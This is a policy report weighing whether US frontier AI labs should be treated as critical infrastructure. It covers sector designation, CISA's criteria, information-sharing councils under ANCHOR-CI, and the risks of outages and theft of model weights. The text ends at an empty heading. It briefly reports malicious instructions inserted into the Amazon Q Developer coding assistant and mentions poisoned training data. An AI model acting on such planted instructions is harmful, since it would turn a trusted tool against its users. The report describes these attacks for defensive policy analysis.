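# Treating Frontier AI Labs as Critical Infrastructure: Sharing Security Information Between Companies and Government

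## What critical infrastructure status is, and how the proposal for AI labs arose

The proposal to treat frontier AI labs as critical infrastructure would have the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, work with government on security much as banks, power companies and telecoms operators already do. Officials would warn the companies about hackers and spies, the companies would tell officials what they see on their own networks, and the government would include them in its emergency planning. The idea arose in the United States, home to most of these companies, and borrows from an American system of statutes, presidential directives and committees that dates from the late 1990s. That system has no sector for AI, and people who want to bring the labs into it mean quite different things by this.

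### The definition in law

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, shortly after the attacks of 11 September. The term covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, that are "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of these. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that this definition is still law and that later statutes often adopt it by reference. Because the definition includes virtual assets, model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model) are in principle as eligible as physical assets such as dams.

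The statute sets a threshold of harm but no way to measure it, and officials have struggled with that from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began asking states for lists of their critical assets in 2004. Its national database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks in it alongside nuclear plants. Congress then ordered a separate, classified list of priority assets, which held 1,404 entries in May 2021. Even so, CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS responsible for this work) and others told government auditors that the results were of little use. It is therefore easy to claim that AI labs meet the statutory definition, and hard to refute that claim. The four criteria CISA has proposed for adding a whole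 new sector are more demanding than the statutory definition.

### Sectors, lead agencies and councils

Presidents built most of the system on top of this definition. Bill Clinton issued the founding directive in 1998, which told federal agencies to work with private companies on protecting the infrastructure those companies owned. Barack Obama issued a new version in 2013. The latest is a 2024 memorandum known as NSM-22, in which Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, listed 16 sectors:

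- chemicals, critical manufacturing, commercial facilities and the defence industrial base
- energy, dams, nuclear power, and water and wastewater
- communications, information technology, financial services and transport
- food and agriculture, healthcare, emergency services, and government facilities

Each sector has a lead agency, officially its Sector Risk Management Agency, which acts as the industry's everyday contact in the federal government. DHS leads or co-leads ten of the 16 sectors, including information technology. The Department of Energy leads energy, and the Environmental Protection Agency leads water. CISA coordinates across all the sectors, since a failure in one often spreads to others.

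Each lead agency works with two councils. The agency chairs a government coordinating council of federal, state and local bodies. Companies and their trade associations organise and run a sector coordinating council, which the agency consults on the sector's risks. Many industries also have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, through which companies exchange information about threats. ISACs grew slowly out of Clinton's directive, and a commission reporting to Congress in December 2000 called them "still embryonic". Companies have generally placed themselves in a sector. The Congressional Research Service describes the sectors as a framework for voluntary partnership with owners and operators who identify themselves as belonging to one.

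In financial services, for example, the Treasury is the lead agency. Every two years, under NSM-22, it assesses the main risks to the sector in consultation with the companies' council and writes a plan for managing them, which DHS draws on for a national plan. The Treasury also tells the intelligence agencies what banks and insurers need to know, and passes intelligence back to the companies. The companies share warnings with each other through their own ISAC. Bank charters and capital requirements come separately from banking law and the banking regulators, so they would remain if the President removed financial services from the list of critical infrastructure sectors.

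On 13 March 2025, DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a legal framework that had allowed the councils to meet in confidence since 2006 by exempting them, in certain circumstances, from the open-meeting rules for federal advisory committees. A few days later, President Trump issued Executive Order 14239, which called on state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness and told his National Security Advisor to draft new policy documents. Those documents were still unavailable in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service still treated NSM-22 as the policy federal agencies carry out. CyberScoop still counted 16 sectors in its August 2026 article *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

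NSM-22 therefore appears to remain in force, although the administration may yet replace it. Part of the system would survive its repeal because Congress has put the definition of critical infrastructure, CISA and the main duties of lead agencies into statute. No statute protected the confidential meetings, so DHS could end them by its own decision. In July 2026 DHS proposed ANCHOR-CI, a successor framework for meetings between government and industry. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) describes a backlash from experts and infrastructure operators before the proposal. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that the new framework also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that it was an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would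 improve on the old arrangement.

### What designation brings, and what it does not

Sector designation, the President's formal recognition of an industry as one of these sectors, mainly gives companies higher priority for federal attention. According to CyberScoop, the support includes help with responding to incidents and keeping operations running, cybersecurity software, and tailored threat intelligence, much of it free. CISA also offers companies vulnerability scanning, intrusion monitoring, and in-person visits from advisers.

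The intelligence is probably more useful to a frontier lab than the software, because a rich company can buy a vulnerability scan but not what the intelligence agencies know about who is trying to steal its model weights. Biden directed those agencies in NSM-22 to write reports on threats to infrastructure at the lowest classification that still protects their sources. When they learn of a specific and credible threat, they are to notify the responsible federal agencies, which should promptly warn the target. The Director of National Intelligence must also prepare a yearly assessment of threats to infrastructure, with a classified version for company staff who hold security clearances. CISA keeps an unpublished list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose disruption could cause cascading harm across the country. Federal agencies use the list to decide whom to help first.

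Delivery on these commitments varies. In spring 2025 the press reported departures from CISA that might eventually include up to a third of its workforce, and by September state officials were complaining of weaker support from its regional offices. Kolasky told CyberScoop that the government should not simply add an AI sector and tell it to function like the others, because the existing 16 are "all over the place" in how they function. How much a lab gained would depend on which agency led the sector and how well the companies organised themselves.

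Companies don't need a licence to operate just because their industry is designated critical infrastructure. Nuclear operators do need one, but they get it from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while the lead agency for their sector is DHS. The Secretary of Energy's power to issue emergency orders to grid operators comes from a statute written for electricity. CISA enforced anti-terrorism standards at chemical facilities until July 2023, when the standards lapsed. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Chemicals remained a designated sector, and CISA continued to offer the same facilities advice, which they did not have to follow.

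Still, designation is a small step towards regulation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, in *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*, calls the lead agencies "non-regulatory" but reads NSM-22 as an admission that voluntary measures have not worked well enough. Biden told each lead agency to develop minum security requirements for its sector where necessary, to look for existing powers to implement them, and to propose legislation where those powers fell short. Larger companies in a critical infrastructure sector would also be covered by the incident-reporting rule that CISA proposed under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). A designated lab would not immediately have a new regulator, but its lead agency's job would include considering whether it needs one.

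### How the proposal arose

Anthropic made an early and influential version of the proposal in a July 2023 blog post, *Frontier Model Security*. The company argued that labs must protect advanced models, their weights and the research behind them from theft and misuse, to a standard far above ordinary commercial practice. Most of the post covers measures labs should take themselves, such as "two-party control", under which employees have no standing access to critical systems and must ask a colleague for time-limited access, giving a reason.

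In its post, Anthropic suggested treating advanced AI as "something akin to 'critical infrastructure'" in the level of partnership between companies and government. It wanted labs to cooperate with government as companies in sectors like financial services do, and it suggested a special sub-sector of information technology as one possible way to organize this. The company wrote that many of the measures could start as voluntary arrangements, and that mandates through government procurement or regulation might be appropriate later. Anthropic had an obvious interest in federal help against state-backed hackers, but it was also inviting obligations on itself, which makes the post harder to dismiss as a request for free protection.

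Two years later, the Trump administration addressed information sharing but not critical infrastructure status for the labs. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DHS create an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about AI security threats across the existing critical infrastructure sectors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC not attached to a particular sector. The plan focused largely on power plants and other facilities that use AI and need to protect it from attack. The labs had a smaller part in the plan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would work with DHS and the Defense Department to help developers protect their technology from theft and sabotage. The administration continued this approach in a 2026 executive order, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, in *Trump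 EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, describes as a voluntary framework for engagement with AI developers rather than a regulatory regime.

In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *The Invisible Backbone* that the President should designate AI as a full critical infrastructure sector through a national security memorandum. The designation would bring a lead agency for AI, a place in the national risk plan, security standards and intelligence assessments written with the industry in mind. The lead agency could also coordinate the use of existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, to secure supply chains in an emergency.

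By then the argument had widened beyond protecting models from theft and misuse, the subject of Anthropic's post. Americans for Responsible Innovation shared that concern but also worried that hospitals, banks, software companies and the military have come to depend on models from a handful of providers, so one compromised model could spread its flaws to everything built on it. This second concern is much closer to the reason for protecting a power grid. It also applies to many more companies, and the proposed sector would include data centres, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers, as well as frontier labs.

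The nonprofit somewhat overstates the present gap when it writes that, without formal recognition, AI has no mechanisms for coordination or information sharing between companies and government. The information technology sector already covers software developers and service providers, and companies generally choose which sectors they belong to, so a lab that wanted to take part could plausibly do so there. The labs do lack a sector and a lead agency devoted to AI, but whether creating them would be worth the trouble is harder to judge than whether AI is important.

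### Status, partnership and duties

"Treating labs as critical infrastructure" can mean giving them a legal status, by adding AI to the President's list as a sector or sub-sector. It can mean a working partnership, in which labs and agencies regularly exchange warnings and plan together. Or it can mean a set of duties, such as reporting incidents and meeting enforced security standards. The three often occur together, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from people using evidence for one to argue for another.

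Critical infrastructure status, a partnership with government, and security duties each need different evidence. Supporters of the status have to show that losing the labs' systems would do debilitating harm to the country. Supporters of a partnership only have to show that the government knows things about attackers that the labs don't, or the reverse. The case for duties depends on whether labs would spend too little on security if left to themselves, which is quite possible, since a stolen model can harm people who were never the lab's customers.

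A person can consistently support one of the three elements, which are partnership with government, critical infrastructure status and duties for the labs, while rejecting another. Anthropic wanted the partnership immediately, saw the status as one useful way to organise it, and left most of the duties for later. The Trump administration has pursued partnership without the status or the duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants all three but makes separate recommendations for the status and the duties, asking the President for the designation and Congress for the power to set security baselines.

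The government can also impose security duties on companies without designating them as critical infrastructure. In 2021, Biden ordered tighter security for software bought by the federal government, which required no change to the list of critical infrastructure sectors. As Anthropic pointed out, software companies then invested heavily in meeting the new standard to keep their federal contracts. Someone who distrusts close ties between AI companies and the security agencies could support a similar rule for the labs, or a statute with penalties, and still oppose the designation and the private meetings that tend to come with it.

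## Do frontier labs meet the test for a critical infrastructure sector?

In 2021, CISA wrote a test for industries that might become new critical infrastructure sectors. The test is in an appendix to the report that the Department of Homeland Security (2021) sent President Biden after Congress ordered a review of the sector list. In its August 2026 report, Americans for Responsible Innovation applied the test to AI and concluded that AI passes.

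### CISA's four criteria

With the criteria as premises, the case for an AI sector goes like this:

1. AI forms a coherent sector, meaning a logical collection of assets, systems or networks that provides a common function to the economy, government or society.
2. Disruptions to it could have debilitating effects on security, the economy, public health or safety.
3. Existing policies, regulators and other mechanisms do not fully address its risks.
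4. The companies and agencies involved need a partnership beyond the ones they already have.

If all four premises hold, CISA's guidance is to recommend designation. CISA listed five questions, but Americans for Responsible Innovation combines two of them in its first premise. The nonprofit also softens the last question by asking only whether the sector "would meaningfully benefit" from coordination, while CISA wanted both a need for coordination and a clear benefit from it.

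CISA described the process as a deliberation with the affected parties that may produce several alternatives, "not a fixed algorithm". An industry could therefore do well on most of the questions and still end up in an existing sector.

### What belongs in an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the sector include any organisation or facility whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. The sector would have four parts: models, data centres, chips and delivery platforms. It would also include other infrastructure built specifically for AI computing, such as a power plant on a data centre campus or the cables that connect AI data centres.

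The four parts depend on each other, since a frontier model can't be used without chips and somewhere to run them, but that doesn't give them a common function. A chip factory makes components, a data centre sells computing and a lab supplies a model. Banks also depend on electricity, and they aren't part of the energy sector. Many of the companies could also fit into the information technology, communications or critical manufacturing sectors.

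Supporters can reply that the existing sectors are no more coherent. The transport sector covers airlines, pipelines and mail, and the government facilities sector includes national monuments. The Department of Homeland Security counted at least 12 changes since 1996 to what the government considers a critical infrastructure sector. By that standard, even the broad AI sector is probably coherent enough.

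A sector limited to frontier labs would be more coherent than most. Its few companies own the same kinds of assets, chiefly model weights and the research behind them, and supply much the same product. It would also be very small, which is one reason to consider making the labs a sub-sector instead.

How broadly the sector is defined affects whether it meets the other criteria. A broad sector more easily meets the second, that its loss would be debilitating, because losing AI data centres or chip supplies would hit every lab and many other businesses at once. The third, that existing sectors don't already cover the risks, is harder for a broad sector to meet because power and telecoms already have lead agencies. A sector limited to the labs meets the third more easily, since labs face risks, such as the theft of model weights, that no existing sector was set up to handle, but it meets the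 second only if losing the labs alone would be debilitating.

Americans for Responsible Innovation takes much of its evidence of possible disruption from the broadly defined sector and the infrastructure around it. It describes large power transformers that can take months or years to replace, and internet exchange points where a single attack could cut several data centres off from their users. But much of its evidence of a governance gap comes from the labs and their models. A sound argument would have to meet all four criteria using the same definition of the sector.

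CISA may be losing interest in drawing these boundaries. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, wants to move away from broad sectors and concentrate on the specific systems adversaries are most likely to attack, which he called the "crown jewels". Officials could then protect a particular store of model weights without first deciding whether labs and chip factories belong in the same sector.

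### How far other sectors depend on the labs

The second criterion needs the most evidence, and Americans for Responsible Innovation provides plenty of evidence on how widely organisations use AI. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64 percent of federal employees and 51 percent of state and local public sector employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. In a 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional software developers used AI tools every day. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI in reviewing drug applications, and banks use it for fraud detection, trading and customer service.

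Most of this evidence shows that people use AI, not that essential services would stop without it. Some of it also isn't about the labs. The nonprofit cites a Treasury report saying that banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, so they started before frontier labs had products to sell them. Researchers and power companies have also long used machine learning to analyse data from the grid. Many of these older systems would presumably keep working if OpenAI and Anthropic both went offline.

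Some of the figures even suggest that dependence on AI is shallow. The nonprofit cites in a footnote a 2025 study in which 60 percent of surveyed organisations had evaluated enterprise-grade generative AI tools but only 5 percent had put them into production. Companies have probably gone further since then, but the study still shows that experimenting with AI is not the same as relying on it.

The military evidence is more recent and more worrying. In 2026 the Pentagon made Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI command-and-control system, an established programme so that it could eventually spread across the armed forces. American forces have also used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in Iran. The nonprofit's source is a March 2026 *Washington Post* article whose headline calls Anthropic's Claude "central" to the campaign. That is much closer to dependence on a particular model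 than anything in the surveys.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study from December, describes AI as becoming essential to civilian infrastructure, specifically to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It contrasts an AI model failure at a bank, which might give a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, with the failure of an AI control system at a utility, which could cut off power or water. This argument supports close attention to how utilities use AI. It supports treating the labs as a critical infrastructure sector only if utilities run those controls on the labs' models, and a control system can use AI without using a frontier model.

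How fast a customer could switch models depends on what the customer uses the model for. An official who drafts memos with one chatbot can open another in minutes. A company whose software sends requests to one lab's model can often redirect them with modest code changes, but must then check that the new model gives acceptable answers. Hospitals may first need a new agreement on patient data, and banks will usually want to validate a model before it influences lending. Those steps could take weeks or months for an organisation that hadn't prepared a substitute. If a large provider failed, its rivals might also lack the computing capacity to take on all its customers at once.

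Americans for Responsible Innovation does not estimate how many hospitals, banks or agencies have a substitute ready. That number would be better evidence of whether labs meet the second criterion than any survey of how often people use AI.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Iranian state media described the targets as "the enemy's technological infrastructure". CyberScoop reports that Iran used drones, and cites the attack and a Ukrainian drone strike on the Russian online retailer Wildberries as examples of how physical attacks can disrupt internet services.

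Governments do attack this kind of facility in wartime. Americans for Responsible Innovation judges risk by threat, vulnerability and consequence. The strikes are good evidence of the first two but weaker evidence of consequence. The nonprofit gives the strikes one sentence, and doesn't say which AI services failed or how long customers went without them.

The strikes also don't fit the proposed sector well. The nonprofit's definition requires a data centre to have AI as its primary purpose, and it isn't clear that a general cloud data centre does, since Amazon's cloud hosts a great deal besides AI. The buildings were also in the Gulf, where an American lead agency can offer advice and warnings but not air defence. If anything, the attack is a reason to protect large cloud data centres whatever they run. Matt Hayden, the former DHS official, told CyberScoop that cloud computing has sought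 its own critical infrastructure status.

### A three-day outage

Suppose a large model provider goes completely offline for three days. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer service stop within minutes. Doctors who dictate notes to an AI system go back to typing them. Banks keep processing payments and running their older fraud models, but their call centres slow down. Software already released continues to work, but fixes and new versions arrive late. By the second day, customers with a prepared substitute have moved to it, and rival labs may be short of capacity.

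An outage would cause worse problems for a few users. Companies increasingly use AI to spot intruders on their networks, and if many of them bought tools built on the same model, they would lose some of their defences at the same time. A military unit might have no time to adapt during an operation, unless its copy of the model ran on a separate classified network and kept working.

A three-day outage of a frontier lab's models in 2026 would be expensive and dangerous for some users, but it probably would not be debilitating for the country. In 2021, ransomware hackers forced Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel system, to shut down for several days, an event that Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) describes as a wake-up call for federal officials. Fuel distributors can't easily replace a major pipeline within a week,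 whereas most users of a language model can do the task themselves, try another model or wait.

This judgment could be wrong. Kolasky writes in *From Code to Concrete* that recent technology disruptions have shown how poorly people understand what could happen when digital infrastructure fails. The judgment could also go out of date quickly. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI gradually to replace human labour, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. A hospital can survive three days without a model while it still has staff who can do the work by hand, but it might not after letting them go. CISA asked whether disruptions *could* be debilitating, so officials could reasonably look a few years ahead.

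### A silent theft

Now suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the same provider's best model. The provider's copy keeps running, customers notice nothing, and the company may not find out for months.

The theft could easily do more damage than the outage, partly because nobody can recall a stolen copy. The thieves could run the model without the safeguards or monitoring that the lab applies to its customers. Anthropic says that its Mythos Preview model, released to selected users in April 2026, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. A state that stole such a model could use it to look for flaws in hospital and utility software that had not yet been fixed.

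Yet the theft fits the legal definition poorly. The statute's wording is "incapacity or destruction", and copying a model causes neither. CISA's wording for new sectors, "disruptions", isn't a much better fit. CISA used broader language in 2019, when it published a list of 55 national critical functions, services so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect. That would cover a secretly altered model, but still not one that was only copied.

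| Wording | Three-day outage | Secretly altered model | Silent theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of 2001: "incapacity or destruction" | Fits | Doubtful | Does not fit |
| CISA's 2021 test: "disruptions" | Fits | Arguable | Does not fit |
| CISA's 2019 list of functions: "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |

The table covers only the type of event. Each would also have to cause debilitating harm.

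Secret alteration may be the strongest of the three cases for an AI sector, because customers can't switch away from a problem they don't know about. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a near miss in July 2025, when an attacker put malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant extension with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. The incident shows how far a single compromise can spread, although it resembles earlier attacks on software suppliers, since the attacker exploited a flaw in the product around the model and left the model's weights alone.

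Supporters have a good answer to the problem with theft. The statutory definition determines which systems count as critical infrastructure, but it doesn't limit which threats the government can help with once a system qualifies. Lead agencies have a legal duty to consider physical and cyber threats to their sectors generally. If labs qualified because an outage would be debilitating, their lead agency could still spend most of its time on theft.

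That answer works in law, but it would oddly exclude a lab with a very dangerous unreleased model and few customers, even though spies would want its weights more than almost anything else in the industry. A company with weaker models might pass because it has millions of business customers. Labs would qualify on the argument that outages would do serious harm, which is the less convincing argument today, even though the purpose is to help them prevent theft.

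If thieves used a stolen model to bring down a power grid, the harm would come from the incapacity of the grid, which already belongs to a critical infrastructure sector. Supporters could still argue that the theft qualifies because it could lead to that harm, but the same reasoning would make the maker of any sufficiently dangerous tool critical infrastructure.

People who worry mainly about theft, as Anthropic did in 2023, would do better to argue directly for a partnership or for security duties. Two steps already taken in this direction do not require an AI sector. A White House memorandum of April 2026 told agencies to share information with companies about foreign distillation campaigns, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports on a House bill introduced on 22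 October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, work with companies on voluntary standards against such attacks.

### Existing frameworks and the gain from coordination

On the third criterion, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no authority governs AI's risks at the scale its use requires. Labs have commercial reasons to protect their own secrets, but that protection doesn't extend beyond the company, and no company can defend itself alone against a determined state. The nonprofit also points to vulnerabilities it considers specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, which can change a model's behaviour in ways that ordinary testing may miss.

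Designation would give the government no new regulatory powers, so it would do little by itself to make a lab secure its weights. Still, CISA asked only whether existing mechanisms *fully* address a sector's risks. They clearly do not for labs, so labs meet that condition, but so would a great many industries.

The fourth criterion is harder to assess. A flaw in one model can reach the hospitals and software companies that build on it, and an attacker who fails at one lab will probably try the next. Both are good reasons to coordinate, but the nonprofit hasn't shown that coordination requires a separate sector. It isn't obvious that a lead agency or a sector council would have prevented either the Amazon Q attack or the strikes in the Gulf. CyberScoop quotes Hayden as expecting the government to cover frontier models as critical infrastructure one day, through either a new sector or existing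 ones such as information technology.

### Why space and the bioeconomy stayed off the list

Two other industries have already tried to become sectors. In 2021, the Department of Homeland Security recommended evaluating new sectors for space systems and for the bioeconomy, the industries that make products from living organisms and biological materials. It did not say that either met the test. The Cipher Brief's *The Biden Administration Left Space Vulnerable to Cyberattack* overstates this by saying that CISA recommended establishing a space sector.

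The case for designating space a critical infrastructure sector was strong. Satellite signals timestamp financial trades, guide aircraft and help synchronise the electric grid. As Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it attacked the ground equipment of the Viasat satellite network, disrupting internet access for tens of thousands of people in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CSC 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, interviewed more than 30 experts and concluded in 2023 that the designation would close gaps in protection and show adversaries that the United States took space security seriously.

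Biden nevertheless kept the list at 16 sectors when he issued NSM-22 in April 2024. A senior official told reporters that space was "really a part of so many different sectors" that separating it did not make sense at the time, according to Nextgov, and the administration planned to revisit the question. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites officials' view that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough to merit a new sector.

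Critics of making space a critical infrastructure sector made similar points. One argument, published in SpaceNews, was that existing sectors such as communications and information technology already covered many of the important satellites. The Heritage Foundation's *The Race for More Space* pointed out that a cross-sector working group and an information-sharing centre for the space industry already existed.

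There was probably a political reason as well. In Via Satellite's *It's Unanimous* (2026), Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, says that the Trump and Biden administrations both seriously debated a space sector, and that the idea stalled largely because companies feared heavy regulation. He thinks they misunderstood what designation does. In the same article, Karen Schwindt, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, gives the structural explanation that space cuts across the existing sectors and is hard to separate from them.

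Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that AI differs from space in two ways. The first is that space already had regulators, such as the Defense Department for military uses and the Federal Communications Commission for satellite communications, while AI has nothing comparable. That is broadly true, but the official quoted in 2024 said space was refused for a different reason, which was that it runs through many sectors. AI does so at least as much, and its presence in hospitals, banks, power companies and the armed forces is central to the nonprofit's own case. By that reasoning, AI looks like a very similar candidate.

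The second claimed difference is that AI has distinctive risks and the bioeconomy did not. This claim is stronger than the first, but only partly right. Poisoned training data has no close equivalent in most industries. But drug companies and chip makers also face theft of valuable designs, and businesses depended on a few operating systems and cloud providers long before they depended on a few AI models. The new risks belong mostly to the models, which again favours a narrow sector over one that includes chip factories and delivery platforms.

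Space companies have meanwhile organised without being designated a critical infrastructure sector. Their information-sharing centre, founded in 2019, has about 120 corporate and academic members and a 24-hour watch centre in Colorado. Its chairman, Sam Visner, still wants a formal sector because it would clarify who does what and warn adversaries that the United States will defend its satellites. Braun told Via Satellite that designation is a "foregone conclusion" and only the date is uncertain. Kolasky expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data centre operators to be designated too, but space still had not been by April 2026, more than four years after DHS recommended the evaluation.

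## Ways to give labs the status, and who would lead

The President could add AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors, as Americans for Responsible Innovation wants. Officials below him could also bring the labs into the system. The Department of Homeland Security could make them a sub-sector of information technology. CISA could add individual labs to the councils of existing sectors, or put a few on its unpublished list of systemically important entities. The quicker routes give a lab less, and later officials can reverse them more easily.

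| Route | Who decides | Likely speed | What a lab gains | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI sector | The President, with advice from DHS | Years | A lead agency, a companies' council and a risk plan for AI | Companies outside the official definition of the sector |
| Sub-sector of information technology | The Secretary of Homeland Security or the President | Months | A council for AI under a lead agency that already exists | Probably chip makers and power suppliers |
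| Adding companies to existing councils | CISA's director | Weeks | A seat in closed meetings with officials | Any company the director does not choose |
| Listing as systemically important | CISA | Weeks | Priority when federal help is scarce | Smaller labs, and labs with few customers |

The speeds are rough estimates, based partly on how long earlier decisions took.

### A new sector

Until 2024, the Secretary of Homeland Security could approve changes to the list of sectors after consulting a White House adviser, under a 2013 Obama directive quoted in DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022). The charter also mentions a 2021 law under which the Secretary must evaluate the list at least every five years and recommend any changes to the President. DHS sent its last report in November 2021, so the next evaluation is due around the end of 2026, which gives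 supporters of an AI sector a formal occasion to press their case. Under a charter issued by CISA (2024), the Secretary consults the Federal Senior Leadership Council, a group of senior officials from across the government, when evaluating the list.

Departments may take years to agree on the contents of a memorandum that a President can sign in a day. Matt Hayden, the former DHS official, told CyberScoop that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would start a bureaucratic turf war. He had seen the same fight over space, which he called "as complicated as trying to find an owner". He said the documents are very hard to finish because every department has to accept the choice of lead agency.

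Officials would also have to decide which organisations belong to a new sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology classify AI systems by how advanced they are, where customers use them and how much harm they could do, and that officials use the results to decide. This could exclude the many small companies whose AI products matter little to national security, while including a lab that has few customers but a dangerous unreleased model. Officials would have to repeat the classification often, because models change much faster than power stations.

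### A sub-sector of information technology

The sub-sector route has a good precedent. In January 2017, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson made election systems a sub-sector of the government facilities sector. He had raised the idea in public only about five months earlier, and many state officials objected. Johnson could move quickly because DHS already helped lead that sector, so he didn't have to take responsibility away from another department.

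The same is true of information technology, which DHS leads. In its 2022 charter, DHS still assumed that the Secretary could establish sub-sectors and simply announce them. Biden's 2024 memorandum replaced the directive behind that power, so a Secretary might now want the President's approval. Either way, the President would not have to settle the turf war Hayden predicts, because the labs would go to a department that already leads their sector.

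Congress may soon make that arrangement more permanent. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the SECURE IT Act would write DHS's role as lead agency for information technology into law and have the department carry it out through CISA. If it passed, the President would need Congress's approval to move that role to another department.

The drawback is that labs would compete for attention with the rest of the software industry. A sub-sector would probably also leave out chip factories and power plants, although that matters little to people who mainly worry about the theft of model weights.

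### Adding or listing individual companies

Under ANCHOR-CI, the new framework for government-industry meetings, CISA's director controls who sits on the sectors' councils. In practice, this is close to the power to add individual companies to existing sectors, which Hayden described. But a council seat doesn't give AI its own lead agency or risk plan, and the director can take the seat away.

CISA could also single out labs without putting them on a council. Nick Andersen, its acting director, favours concentrating on fewer organisations. In May 2026 he described plans to rank infrastructure operators by importance and write "joint action plans" with them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*. Starks (2026) reports in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that by November CISA had picked about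 100 vital companies for these talks.

A lab on a list like that would get help soon, without waiting for the President to define an AI sector. But the list of systemically important entities is secret, so customers and rival companies cannot tell whether a lab is on it or challenge the choice. CISA also fills the list according to the effects of disruption, which favours labs with many customers over labs with the models that spies most want to steal. CISA could, and probably should, choose labs for its talks on a different basis.

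### What ANCHOR-CI replaced

The old Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council existed because of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Under that law, an agency that regularly meets a group of outsiders to get their collective advice must announce the meetings, open them to the public and give access to the papers. A power company will not describe its weaknesses in a public meeting, so the council relied on a power Congress had given the Secretary of Homeland Security to exempt advisory bodies from the law.

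The exemption was needed only for meetings meant to produce group advice or recommendations, according to CISA's (2024) answers to common questions about the council. Officials could brief companies without it, so after the council ended, the government could still warn a lab about an attack, and a lab could still call CISA. But the companies lost a private forum where they could work out joint recommendations with officials.

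Some companies cut back on sharing more than the law required. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that the oil and gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government. The money saved was small by federal standards. In the 2022 charter, DHS estimated that the council would need five full-time staff and about $1.1 million a year in operating costs.

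### Who can meet under ANCHOR-CI

DHS established ANCHOR-CI on 1 July 2026 with a seven-page notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, written by a former CISA employee, describes four kinds of council:

- sector councils, which continue the old councils for the 16 sectors
- cross-sector councils, for threats that affect several sectors at once
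- industry councils, for industries that don't fit neatly into one sector
- regional councils, for the risks of a particular part of the country

A frontier lab could join any of the first three. The former CISA employee suggests AI threats as a subject for a cross-sector council, but an industry council might suit the labs better because its members could focus on protecting models. A cross-sector council would also have to consider how hospitals and utilities use those models. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* lists cloud providers, data centre operators and advanced technology firms among the industries that have long lacked a natural place in the system. CISA could therefore convene the labs in private without anyone first deciding that AI is a sector.

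The government has much more control over council membership than before. Companies organised and ran the old sector councils themselves, although the lead agency had to confirm each year that a council was balanced. Under ANCHOR-CI, lead agencies can recommend members and CISA's director makes the final decision. According to HSToday, CISA also approves the councils' leaders and outside experts.

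FDD thinks this could let CISA gather the right people faster in an emergency. It also cites a 2022 warning from CISA's industry advisers that the sectors varied in their ability to help manage national risks. Bob Kolasky, the former CISA official, also complains that the existing sectors function unevenly. A director who can appoint members could fix a weak council without waiting for its companies to reorganise themselves.

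The same power could make a council less useful to a lab that disagrees with the administration, because a lab that expects to lose its seat for giving unwelcome advice has a reason to keep quiet. HSToday asks whether more federal oversight will weaken the independence that made the councils good places for candid discussion. FDD wants CISA to publish its eligibility rules and explain its membership decisions. That seems like the minimum, especially in an industry with so few companies that excluding one could remove a large share of the expertise.

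### Confidentiality and liability

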